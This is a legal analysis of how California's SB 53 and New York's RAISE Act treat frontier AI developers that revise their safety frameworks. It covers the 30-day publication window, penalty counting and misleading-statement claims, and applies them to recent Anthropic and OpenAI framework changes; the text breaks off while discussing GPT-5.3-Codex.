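On the published-text reading, the version on the website governs until the developer replaces it. This reading relies on the main duty in both acts, to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The four verbs share one object, so the developer should have to obey the same document it publishes. The 30 days then give the developer more time to publish a changed framework, but don't suspend its duty to follow the published one. New York's legislative findings also support this reading. They justify mandatory disclosure partly by the need for "timely and accurate information," and a framework that the company has privately abandoned is neither timely nor accurate.

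A developer relying on the adopted text can argue that the 30-day provision is a specific exception to the general rule that it must obey and publish the same document. The state can reply that the phrase "modified frontier AI framework" only describes the new text and does not set when it becomes binding. But the published-text reading works only if a developer makes a modification when it adopts the new text and becomes bound by that text when it publishes it. If a developer did not "make" a modification until it published one, the 30 days could never start before publication, and no developer could ever publish late.

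The adopted-text reading would give developers considerable freedom. A company could drop a test in an internal document on 1 March, release a model the next day, and tell the public on 31 March. It could release several models in that month. On 25 March, before the website had changed, it could also restore its promise to run the test. It would still have to publish the weakened version and a reason for it by 31 March, because the publication rule applies to each material modification. Anyone who checked a release against the framework on the website would have to wait 30 days to learn whether they had used the right text.

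On the published-text reading, a developer would have to post the new version before acting on it. This is a light burden, because a company can post the text on the day its board approves it and can arguably take the rest of the 30 days to write the justification. The new version could still be as weak as the company liked. The company would lose only the ability to act on the new version before making it public.

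The published-text reading is stricter than the adopted-text reading on a developer that weakens its framework, but more lenient on one that strengthens it. If a developer adopts a stricter security standard on 1 March and fails to follow it on 10 March, before publishing it, the developer is in breach on the adopted-text reading but not on the published-text reading. An Attorney General who argued for the published text in a case of weakening would have to accept that this developer was not in breach.

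The adopted-text reading fits the definition and the modification provision slightly better. The published-text reading fits the purpose of the acts much better, because the public gains little from a commitment that a company can privately suspend for a month. A court could adopt either reading. A developer can avoid the question by publishing its new version before acting on it, which is safe under both.

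If the adopted text governs, a case may depend on the exact date of adoption, and the developer holds the evidence. New York's superseded 2025 text, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack as *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of the safety protocol, "including records and dates of any updates or revisions", for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The replacement text has no such duty, and neither does SB 53. The only information either law requires a developer to retain is what it redacts. A developer that wants to rely on an unpublished version should still keep the text and a dated approval, since a chat message telling staff to skip a test would be hard to present as a documented protocol.

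New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to settle which version a developer had to obey. It may also consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which would help date each version. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and only to the definitions of the models and companies that SB 53 covers.

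### Four sequences of dates

The effect of these rules is easiest to see by changing the order of events in one example. A large developer releases the same model in both states in March 2027, when both laws are in force. Version 1 of its framework promises an outside test before every release, version 2 drops the promise, and no outsider tests the model.

Assume that dropping the promise is a material modification, that the developer follows its own amendment procedure, that version 2 still covers all ten required matters, and that the transparency report discloses that no outsiders took part.

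| Case | Version 2 adopted | Model released | Version 2 published | Violations if the adopted text governs | Violations if the published text governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | 10 March | 1 March | None | None |
| B | 1 March | 10 March | 30 March | None | Release without the test |
| C | 15 March | 10 March | 15 March | Release without the test | Release without the test |
| D | 1 March | 10 March | 20 April | Late publication | Late publication; release without the test |

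In case A, the developer dropped a safeguard nine days before it would have applied, and violated neither act. A state lawyer could still ask whether the developer's published reason for the change was honest, or look for violations of other laws, but has no claim that the developer broke its framework.

In case B, the developer satisfied the publication rule by publishing version 2 on 30 March, one day before the deadline. Its release breached the compliance duty only if version 1 still governed on 10 March, during the 30-day gap. The transparency report was due by 10 March, so for 20 days a reader could see a framework that promised an outside test next to a report that recorded none, with no explanation. Anything the developer told the public about its compliance in that time could raise a separate issue under the statement rule.

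Case C is a breach on either reading, because version 1 was both the adopted and the published text when the developer released the model. The penalty could be up to $1 million in each state. The developers in cases A and C released the same untested model and gave the same public explanation, but the developer in case A published the change nine days before the release and the developer in case C five days after. The timing matters to people outside the company, because customers, officials and researchers in case A had nine days to object or decide not to use the model, while those in case C learned of the change when the model was already in use. A court could still treat the developer's prompt publication as a reason for a smaller penalty, because both acts tie the amount to the severity of the violation.

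In case D the developer published 20 days after the deadline, which is a violation on either reading. The state would rely on the published text to allege the untested release as a second violation. It might also propose a compromise in which the adopted text protects a developer only if it publishes on time. This has some appeal, because a developer would then lose something real by missing the deadline. But neither act contains a forfeiture clause, and under the compromise nobody, including the developer, could have known on 10 March whether the release was lawful, because that would depend on whether the developer met a deadline three weeks later.

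A third violation in case D would require another fact. For example, if the company had told customers on 5 April that it followed the framework published on its website, the state could argue that this was a misleading statement about compliance.

### Counting the violations and the penalty

With those three violations, the maximum penalty in case D is $3 million in California, at $1 million each. In New York it is $7 million: $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two. These totals rest on several assumptions:

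- The court finds that the release breached the framework, which it probably would not do on the adopted-text reading.
- The state proves the misleading statement, and the good-faith exception doesn't apply.
- The late framework and the late justification count as one violation. Both acts penalise failure to publish "a compliant document", and a state lawyer could argue that these are two documents.
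- Twenty days of delay count as one violation. The RAISE Act supports this, because its separate penalty for failing to file an ownership statement is $1,000 "for each day", and the legislature did not use that wording in the Attorney General's penalty section. SB 53 has no daily penalty either.
- The developer released one untested model. Each further model could add a violation.
- In New York, violations that the state proves in the same lawsuit can count as "subsequent" to one another.

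The last assumption is the least secure. The New York State Senate's text of the penalty section does not define "subsequent violation". Other New York provisions are more specific. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 882*, an unrelated consumer provision, applies its higher penalty to a second or subsequent violation "in any twelve month period". Another provision on the Senate's website sets a penalty of $100 for the first violation and $200 "for each violation thereafter", with a total limit of $1,000. The RAISE Act has neither a time period nor a total limit.

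If "subsequent" means a violation committed after a court has penalised an earlier one, the New York maximum in case D falls to $3 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to have read the original RAISE Act this way, since its July 2025 analysis of SB 53 described New York's higher penalty as one for "repeat offenses". But a committee in another state is weak authority. If the developer already had a violation from an earlier case, all three violations could be subsequent, and the maximum would be $9 million.

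Both states could sue over the same conduct, which would bring the total to $10 million. For a developer that only just meets the revenue test, that is about 2 per cent of annual revenue, or roughly a week's worth. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.02 per cent, or less than two hours' worth. Delaying a major release by a few days to complete an outside test could easily cost such a company more than the maximum penalty for skipping the test.

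California's legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's September 2025 analysis. At the old limit, case D could have cost the developer $30 million in California alone. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence, and 30 per cent for repeat offences. Those penalties would have applied only where a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, but they would have grown with the size of the model, whereas the limits in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the same for every company.

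### Whether the duty to adhere reduces to disclosure

Case A is the basis for the most serious objection to the compliance duty, which is that it amounts to no more than a duty to disclose. The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer must do what its framework requires at the time it acts.
2. It can change the framework at any time, without permission, if it follows its own amendment procedure and publishes the change and a reason.
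3. So whenever it wants to do something that the framework forbids, it can first remove the prohibition and then act, without breaching the compliance duty.
4. For anything it has not yet done, therefore, the acts oblige it only to disclose.

The argument is sound, but revising the framework frees the developer from the old version only for conduct after the new version takes effect. Step 3 depends on the word "first", and a developer that has already acted cannot revise the framework first. The 30-day question therefore affects which conduct the argument covers. On the published-text reading, the developer must disclose the change before it acts, whereas on the adopted-text reading it can act first and disclose up to 30 days later.

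The legislative record supports both sides. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) declare an intent "to create more transparency" and say that collective safety "will depend in part on" developers taking due care, which sounds more like a hope than a command. The committee also changed its description of the safety document between its two analyses of the bill. In July 2025 it wrote that the document would ensure "a baseline standard of safety practices to protect the public". By September, this had become "a baseline standard of transparency for their processes".

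Over the same two months, however, the duty itself became stronger. According to the committee's summary, the July bill required a developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety protocol. The September version added "comply with". The July bill already contained the 30-day rule, so legislators added the duty to comply to a scheme that already let developers revise their protocols. They may have meant this duty to replace the outside compliance audits that the July amendments would have required from 2030 and that the September version omitted, but the analyses don't give a reason. A court would be reluctant to treat the added words as having no effect.

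In both case A and case C, the developer published its new version and its reason on the day it adopted them, and its transparency report was accurate. A law that required only prompt and honest disclosure would treat the two cases alike. The release in case C is unlawful only because of the compliance duty. That duty closes a gap identified by a group of experts convened by Governor Newsom. The July analysis quoted their point that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol "may not violate any existing laws".

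This leaves a smaller duty than the phrase "comply with" suggests, but companies could still easily breach it. A company may miss a promised test because a team is late, because nobody checks the framework before a launch, or because managers would rather not announce that they are dropping the test. In each case the company has not revised its framework, so it cannot rely on its right to do so. The duty is much less effective against a company that plans ahead, because its lawyers can compare each release plan with the framework and remove any commitment that the plan would break. The precision of the commitment also matters. Case C is clear only because the developer promised in version 1 to test before every release. If it had promised tests "as appropriate", it might not have needed version 2.

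Contract law has a similar problem with promises that one side can cancel at will. Courts have generally treated such a promise as empty if that side can cancel without notice, but as binding if it must give notice first, even short notice. The analogy is loose, because a framework is not a contract and the public gives nothing in return for it. Still, it shows why the 30-day period matters more than its length suggests. If the published text governs, a developer must at least give notice before it stops keeping a promise, whereas if the adopted text governs, it can stop without the public knowing for up to a month.

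## Whether an openly published weakening can still be misleading

A developer that revises its framework before it acts does not breach the compliance duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized SB 53 for letting a company discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". The state would turn to the statement rule instead, but the developer has a good defense there too. An accurate update that openly withdraws a promise of outside tests can hardly mislead readers about whether the promise still stands.

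Both acts also require the developer to make this announcement, and a court would be reluctant to penalise a developer for an honest notice that the law required. The statement rule covers what a developer says about its safety measures and leaves the choice of measures to the developer. If everything the developer has said is true, the state has no claim under the rule, however far the developer has weakened its framework.

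But the company has usually made other statements besides the new text. The example company gave a reason for dropping its outside tests and probably described the change in a blog post. Older pages on its website may still mention the tests, and its staff answer questions from customers and reporters. It also published the original promise. The state can examine each of these statements separately, and an accurate new framework does not make any of them true.

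### What the state has to prove

The statement rules in California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act cover false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, a developer's "management of catastrophic risk" and "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Neither act limits the rule to the documents that developers must publish, so such a claim in an interview or an email to a customer can breach it.

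"Misleading" is wider than "false", because a true statement can mislead by leaving something out. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission, or silence, does not breach a federal securities rule against misleading statements, although a half-truth can. That decision does not bind a court interpreting SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but both acts also refer to making a statement, so a court might well make the same distinction.

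The state does not have to prove that the developer knew its statement was untrue, that anyone relied on it, or that it caused harm. The developer's main protection is the good-faith exception, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed among the amendments that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, so a company that sincerely believed a claim but never checked it may not qualify.

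Neither act specifies who must prove good faith, but courts often place the burden of proving an exception on the party that relies on it. In the online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant guessed that bad faith would be hard to prove in court. That is probably right, but the state can also defeat the exception by showing that the statement was unreasonable, and company files may be enough to show that.

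### A justification that misstates the reason or the risk

A developer that gives a reason for removing a safeguard makes a statement about its "management of catastrophic risk". If it adds that the change will not make its models more dangerous, it also makes a statement about "catastrophic risk from its frontier models".

Suppose the example company's stated reason, that outside testing had become too slow, is untrue. The testers had reported that the last model gave useful help with a dangerous pathogen, and executives dropped the tests to avoid another such report. The state would have to prove the real reason from messages, minutes or witnesses, and then show that the difference between the stated and real reasons was material. Here it clearly is, because the real reason reveals a danger found in the last model. If the real reason had been cost, the lie would matter much less, since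 readers would learn nothing about the danger from either reason.

The company will most likely reply that it had several reasons and gave one of them. Large organisations often do have several reasons for a decision, and the acts do not require a complete list. But if delay was a minor concern and the pathogen report drove the decision, a justification that cites only delay is a half-truth, and the state can argue that it is misleading without proving it false.

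The company could also argue that its reason made no difference, because the law let it drop the tests for any reason. California courts have accepted a similar argument in fraud cases. *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996) describes an earlier California Supreme Court ruling on a welder named Hunter, who resigned after his supervisor falsely told him that the company had decided to eliminate his job. Hunter could not sue for fraud, because his employer could have dismissed him anyway and the lie left him no worse off. The argument should still fail under SB 53, because Hunter lost for lack of harmful reliance, and SB 53's statement rule does not require any reliance. At most, the developer's freedom to act without a good reason might persuade a court to set a lower penalty.

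Whose good faith counts is a harder question. The communications employee who wrote the justification may have believed the reason an executive gave her. But the rule applies to the developer, and a company whose executives knew the truth would struggle to show that it acted in good faith. Otherwise a company could protect any false statement by having an uninformed person write it.

Claims about risk are usually opinions, such as "we believe this change does not increase the risk". In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. On that approach, the company's claim would not be misleading if its safety staff had studied the change and agreed, but it would be if they had reported the opposite or if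 nobody had studied the change. The committee's analysis suggests that legislators had this kind of concealment in mind. It cited the tobacco industry's concealment of its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer as the conduct that the disclosure rules should prevent.

The state may already hold some of the evidence in the risk summaries that California's Office of Emergency Services receives. If a summary describes a growing danger in the same month that the public justification describes a stable one, the two documents conflict. According to the committee, the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, so the Attorney General would probably have to ask for the summaries. Employees are another likely source, and the committee noted that the bill's whistleblower protections cover reports of falsehoods in a developer's framework or transparency reports. But legislators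 removed contractors from those protections, which the committee pointed out leaves outside testers and auditors with none. In the pathogen example, outside testers know the most about the real reason.

A cautious company can reduce its exposure by giving a shorter reason. In the same online discussion, another participant objected that the rule encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and someone replied that the required documents stop them from avoiding it altogether. Similarly, the rule encourages developers to say little about why they weakened a framework, but they must still give some reason. Reassuring justifications are the most likely to create liability, whereas a sentence such as "we have reallocated our testing budget" contains very little that could be false.

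### A loosening described as a strengthening or a clarification

Companies rarely announce that they have lowered a standard. Suppose the example company replaces "outside experts will test each model" with "we use outside experts where they add the most value", and announces the change under the headline "Strengthening our approach to testing". The headline concerns the company's "management of catastrophic risk", so the statement rule applies. The state has to show that the new text requires less than the old one and that the announcement gave readers the opposite impression. Evidence for this is easier to find than evidence that a company gave a false reason for a change, because both versions of the framework were public.

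The developer will point out that it published the new text alongside the headline, so anyone could compare the old and new versions. This is a serious argument, because courts in securities cases ask whether a statement misled a reasonable reader given all the available information. It is most persuasive if the company posted a marked-up comparison, and much less so if it replaced the old file, leaving readers nothing to compare the new text with. An accurate paragraph deep in a long document may also fail to correct a false headline, since many more people will read the headline.

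A developer has a better defence when it weakens one safeguard and strengthens another in the same revision. For example, a company might drop outside tests, double its security budget and describe the result as stronger overall. That description is an opinion about a trade-off on which people can reasonably disagree. If the company's safety staff had weighed the two changes and concluded that the total risk would fall, the good-faith exception should protect the claim even if outside experts later thought it wrong. The defence would be weaker if nobody compared the changes until a journalist asked. Even if the overall claim is protected, an announcement that describes the security budget at length and never mentions the outside tests could still mislead readers about the tests.

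"Clarification" is a narrower claim. It tells the public that the commitment always had this meaning, and the state can test that against the company's past practice. If the company's release checklist required an outside test for every model until last month, the company read the old text as requiring one, and the edit changed the commitment. If its staff had always disagreed about an ambiguous sentence, the word is fair, and the good-faith exception would probably cover the company even if a court later preferred the stricter reading.

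### Old promises that stay on the website

Suppose that after the revision, a page on the company's website still says "Outside experts test every model before we release it". The statement is now untrue, and it concerns both the management of risk and the "implementation" of the framework. But both acts forbid a developer to "make" a misleading statement, and the company would argue that it made this one two years ago, when it was true, and has not repeated it since.

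The reply works for documents that readers understand as historical. A 2026 transparency report that describes how outside experts tested a particular model remains accurate after the company abandons such tests, because it records what happened to that model. But a visitor will read an undated page in the present tense as describing current practice, and the company is choosing to keep it up. No court appears to have decided whether that choice counts as making a statement under either act. The state has a stronger case if the company does something new with the page, such as linking to it from a product launch, sending it to a customer or editing another paragraph on it.

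Some transparency reports fall between these two kinds of document. A report might state that outside experts "will re-test this model every six months". If the company later drops re-testing for all its models, it knows that this prediction is wrong, but customers still use the report to judge the model. The company can argue that a reader should check a dated promise against the current framework. That would be a fair answer if the report linked to the framework and said that the framework might change.

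The good-faith exception will decide most cases. Large companies have thousands of web pages, so failing to update one for a week after a revision looks like an honest and reasonable mistake, but leaving it for six months after an employee pointed it out does not. The business groups that wanted changes to SB 53 asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation without penalty, and the act contains no such period. Correcting the page should therefore reduce the penalty without removing the violation. As a simple precaution, the company can search its website for the old commitment on the day it publishes the new text, and add a dated notice to any older report that mentions it.

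### A claim of compliance before the new text is public

Suppose a company adopts a weaker safety framework and publishes it 30 days later. In between, a bank asks whether the company follows its safety framework, and a sales manager says yes. The bank can consult only the old version, which promises outside tests, but the company has just released a model without any.

The state would rely on the words "compliance with, its frontier AI framework". If the published version still governs, the answer is false. If the adopted version governs, the answer is literally true, but the bank cannot know that the framework on the website is out of date, and a reasonable customer would understand the answer as a promise about the published text. The state therefore has an argument under the statement rule whichever version the developer had to obey, which is not true under the compliance duty.

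The acts give the developer 30 days to publish the new framework and its justification, but neither act permits the company to make claims about compliance in the meantime. The developer's best reply is that using time the law allows cannot be misleading, which would be persuasive if the company had said nothing. The sales manager could have answered that the company had revised the framework and would publish the new version by the end of the month.

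A company that releases a model during the gap cannot easily stay silent, because it must then publish a transparency report. A report that mentions "our framework" without identifying the version encourages readers to compare it with the old text. The company can avoid this by naming the version and its date, or by publishing the new text on the day of the release.

The exception protects the developer more here than it does when the developer has given a false reason. The law is unsettled on which version of the framework governs, so a developer that took careful advice could reasonably believe it was complying. That belief would protect the claim of compliance, but it would give less protection against the complaint that the developer knew the bank was reading an obsolete document and did not mention it. If the sales manager did not know about the revision, the question is whether the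 developer took reasonable steps to tell the staff who answer such questions.

### A promise the developer never meant to keep

The remaining theory concerns the original promise. If the company never intended to carry out the outside tests, the state could argue that the old framework was itself a false statement about the "management of catastrophic risk" from the day the company published it. This theory matters most when the developer otherwise acted correctly by withdrawing the promise before any release, publishing the change on time, and giving an honest reason.

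California has long treated insincere promises as a form of deception. Under section 1572 of the Civil Code, which concerns contracts, one form of actual fraud is a promise "made without any intention of performing it", as the California Supreme Court (2013) noted in a case about written agreements. Section 1710 includes the same kind of promise in its definition of deceit, the civil wrong of causing someone loss by deceiving them. A statement about the future is not false when someone makes it, but a promise also implies that the person making it currently intends to keep it, and that can be false.

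In *Lazar*, for example, Rykoff-Sexton persuaded Andrew Lazar, the president of his family's restaurant equipment company in New York, to join it in Los Angeles by promising a secure job and rising pay. Rykoff, which was in the same trade, refused him a written contract, saying "our word is our bond". Lazar alleged that Rykoff was already planning a merger that would eliminate his job, and that a company policy limited annual raises to 2 or 3 per cent. Rykoff dismissed him two years after he arrived. The California Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, amounted to promissory fraud, which is fraud by insincere promise, and that such a claim does not depend on whether the promise is enforceable as a contract.

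That last point helps the state, because a safety framework is not a contract and the developer may change it at will. A commitment can be legally revocable and still be insincere. The two code sections do not apply directly, however, since they protect people who enter contracts or change their position because of a lie. The state would have to borrow the reasoning for a different statute, whose requirements compare as follows:

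| Element | Fraud in California | Statement rule |
|---|---|---|
| False representation | Yes; concealment can be enough | Yes; the statement must be "materially false or misleading" |
| Knowledge that it was false | Yes | No, but the good-faith exception may apply |
| Intent to make someone rely on it | Yes | No |
| Justified reliance | Yes | No |
| Resulting damage | Yes | No, but severity affects the penalty |

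There are good reasons to think this reasoning applies to SB 53. When the legislature banned false statements, California courts had treated insincere promises as false statements for decades, and nothing in SB 53 suggests that the legislature wanted a narrower meaning. The committee's remark about whistleblowers who report misrepresentations in a framework also implies that a framework can contain them, and much of a framework describes what the company will do. New York courts also recognise fraud by insincere promise, so the same argument is available under the RAISE Act.

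The compliance duty applies to a sincere promise that the company breaks, while the statement rule would apply to an insincere promise even if the company withdrew it before breaking it. This difference weakens an answer the developer can give, that the legislature dealt with broken commitments through the compliance duty and did not need a second route to the same penalty.

Proof is the larger obstacle. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needs more than non-performance to prove that the defendant never intended to perform. Tenzer, a Superscope board member, said the chairman had promised him a 10 per cent fee for finding a buyer. After Tenzer revealed the buyer's name, the inside directors voted against paying him. According to a litigators' guide in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, Tenzer alleged that the chairman knew all along that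 the directors he controlled would block the fee, and the court found this enough for a trial. The guide advises lawyers to look for facts from the time of the promise. Later conduct also has some value as evidence. A 1991 appellate decision, quoted by the legal research company Alexi, gives the example of a defendant who fails to carry out a pledge immediately.

These cases suggest that a state lawyer should look for evidence that the company did not intend to keep the promises in its framework. The company may have promised outside tests while its budget had no money for them or its release schedule left no time for them. It may already have had a draft of the next version, without the promise, on the day it published the first. Knowing that a promise is impossible to keep can also show that a company did not intend to keep it, as the court recognised in *Lazar* by citing a 1948 case. A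 company would be open to that argument if it promised a security standard after its engineers had said they could not reach it.

The developer's best reply is that it promised to follow the framework while the framework was in force, and everyone knew that the law let it change the text. On this view, a company that expects to revise a commitment next year has not lied about it. The reply is correct for most revisions, and it marks an important difference from *Lazar*, in which Rykoff allegedly promised security while secretly planning to treat Lazar as an employee it could dismiss at any time.

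The reply that a company is free to revise its framework fails when the company planned to withdraw a promise before it could have any effect. Suppose the company promises in January to test each model before release, has its next release due in March, and has already decided to delete the promise in February, after it closes a round of investment. Its freedom to revise does not explain why it published the promise, and the obvious explanation is that it wanted investors to believe something untrue.

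The good-faith exception matters little when a company never meant to keep its promise, because proof of that is also proof of bad faith. It matters more for promises that were honest but unrealistic. Under the notes to California's standard jury instruction, reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. 1902. False Promise*, a promise made in good faith is not fraud merely because the person fails to keep it. The statement rule could be stricter, since its exception covers an honest statement only if it was also reasonable. But the state would first have to show that the promise was false or misleading. Since a sincere promise truthfully states the company's intention, the state could show this only by arguing that the promise also implied that the company had the means to keep it.

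An insincere promise was not a violation if the company published it before the relevant act took effect. To use the statement rule, the state would have to show that the company repeated the promise after that date, or argue that leaving the framework on the website counts as making the statement again.

### Why corporate codes of conduct are a weaker precedent than they look

A developer that faces any of these claims about an old promise will probably cite the cases on corporate codes of ethics. The most useful to it is *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Hewlett-Packard had publicly praised its high ethical standards, and its chief executive then violated the company's code. Shareholders sued for securities fraud, and the court held that they had no claim. According to The D&O Diary (2017),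 a blog about the liability of company directors, the three judges unanimously found that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational" and that statements about it are not "objectively verifiable". They thought the shareholders' reading untenable because it could turn almost any misconduct at a company with a code into securities fraud.

A developer would argue that its framework is the same kind of document, because it sets out what the company hopes to do and reasonable readers know that companies fall short. It would also argue that a commitment it later drops was never a statement of fact.

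The comparison fails because a large developer must "comply with" its framework and pays a penalty if it does not. Federal rules require public companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior officers, and to explain why if they have none, but do not require anyone to obey the code. A reader could therefore take Hewlett-Packard's code as a statement of values, but can take a frontier AI framework as a description of what the company is legally bound to do until it changes the text. Anthropic described the bill this way in a letter of support that the committee quoted, writing that companies would "be publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks" or face penalties.

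The legislature also applied the statement rule to claims about compliance with the framework, which would be pointless if those claims were too vague to be false. The court's worry about turning all misconduct into fraud applies much less here, because only the Attorney General can bring a claim, the subject is limited to catastrophic risk, and the penalty is capped.

The wording of each commitment still matters. "Outside experts will test each model before release" is objectively verifiable because one can check whether the tests took place. "We strive to work with the best outside experts" is close to the language the Ninth Circuit had in mind, and the legal duty to comply does not make it more precise. A company that rewrites its duties as aims therefore weakens how both the statement rule and the compliance duty apply to it.

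### An accurate announcement of a lower standard

Suppose the example company had published this explanation: "We have stopped outside testing because it delays our releases. Our safety team believes this increases the risk that our models will help someone build a biological weapon. We have decided to accept that risk." If all of this is true, and the company meant its old promise when it made it and has since removed it from every page, the state has no claim under the statement rule. The announcement contains nothing false, and it isn't misleading because it admits that the company's models have become more dangerous.

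The result would be the same if the company's reasons were foolish or its estimate of the risk were alarming, because the rule sets no standard for the decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same point about the original framework, which a company could use to announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) traces this to the structure of SB 53, under which companies are expected to describe what they are doing but not to prove that it works. The commentary adds that such a law would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but would have given an impression of official oversight.

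Few companies would publish an explanation as blunt as that one, and the statement rule matters in practice mostly because companies are under pressure to soften such explanations. A company that wants to sound safer than it is has to make claims that the state can check. But a company can lower its standards as far as it likes without breaching the rule if it describes its safety accurately, or if it gives a short, neutral reason and claims nothing more.

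## How actual revisions and disputes fare under these tests

Several developers have rewritten their safety frameworks since early 2025, and the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own. No court or Attorney General appears to have ruled on any of these episodes under SB 53, so a verdict depends on applying the statutory text to the public record. Only California's act could apply, because New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main changes to the documents themselves were these:

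| Document | Date | Commitment before | Commitment after | SB 53 in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Safeguards did not depend on rivals; persuasion was a tracked risk | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones; persuasion no longer tracked | No |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | A draft made up largely of placeholders | No deployment of a model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test | No |
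| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall short | No general pledge to pause alone; new goals and outside reviews | Yes, but the policy is probably not the statutory framework |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | No public document expressly matched to SB 53 | Risk tiers for three of four dangers, with mitigations "as appropriate" | Yes |
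| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework rewrite | Announced 18 August 2026 | Version 2 | No new version apparently published by early December | Yes, but the framework of May 2026 is the designated one |

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day it took effect, almost eight weeks after SB 53 came into force. Until then, the company had promised to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached specified capabilities. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls this the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a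 competitor.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a problem that no company can solve alone. Quantilus' *AI Safety Promises Are Changing Here's How to Protect Your Organization*, a vendor's blog post, quotes Anthropic's argument that unilateral pauses could leave "developers with the weakest protections" setting the pace. Gallagher quotes two senior figures at the company. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments by itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

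The rewrite also added commitments, including a public roadmap of safety goals and, under certain conditions, mandatory outside review of the company's risk reports (Kim, 2026, *Anthropic Unveils RSP Version 3 with Major AI Safety Overhaul*). GovAI hoped other companies would adopt the roadmaps and risk reports too.

Anthropic is almost certainly not liable under the compliance duty, because the Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary document. Anthropic also published the new version on time and gave a reason. Even if the policy had been the statutory framework, the state would therefore have had to show that Anthropic trained or released a model before 24 February without the safeguards that the old text required, and Gallagher does not allege that it did.

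The statement rule does apply to a voluntary policy, but here too there is little evidence of a violation. The stated reason is consistent with the personal accounts that Kaplan and Karnofsky gave openly, and all three concern competition. The state would have a stronger case if executives had given one reason in public and another in private.

Karnofsky's account matters for enforcement in a different way. A company that has promised "if the model can do X, we will do Y" can avoid Y by concluding that the model cannot do X. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under the pressure to reach that conclusion. But if a company did, its published assessment would be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and the state would have to prove that from test results and internal messages. SB 53 probably increases the pressure, because a company can now face a penalty for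 releasing a model without a promised safeguard, in addition to the delay of putting the safeguard in place.

Gallagher mainly criticizes the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic designated as its SB 53 document. She describes it as significantly thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them, and thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant because the framework is easy to satisfy. A company could reply that tiers inform its decisions without dictating them. But if she is right, Anthropic never had to remove the pledge to pause from anything SB 53 bound it to follow, because it had left the pledge out of the statutory document two months before abandoning it in the voluntary policy.

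### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework is the clearest example of a competitor exception. In version 2, the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

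In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would handle it through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Marchetti (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, reports that critics complained the company had dropped the category quietly.

Neither change could have led to liability under SB 53, which did not become law until September 2025. The compliance duty took effect on 1 January 2026 and applied to whatever framework a developer had on that day, so it did not cover a promise that a company had dropped in 2025. New York's act will work the same way a year later, after developers have had all of 2026 to make changes.

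The clause would still have been unusual in a statutory framework because OpenAI promises to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, which the publication rule does not require when a developer later uses a competitor exception. If a developer had this wording in its statutory framework and relaxed a safeguard after a rival's release without announcing it, the developer would breach the compliance duty. The other conditions would also bind the developer, but the state would find it much harder to prove that an adjustment had "meaningfully" increased overall risk than that the developer had failed to announce it. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause.

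### GPT-5.3-Codex and a clause that OpenAI called ambiguous

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 involved no revision to a framework. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning that the model might meaningfully help someone cause real damage through hacking. According to Fortune (2026), the framework bars the release of a High-rated model until safeguards are in place.

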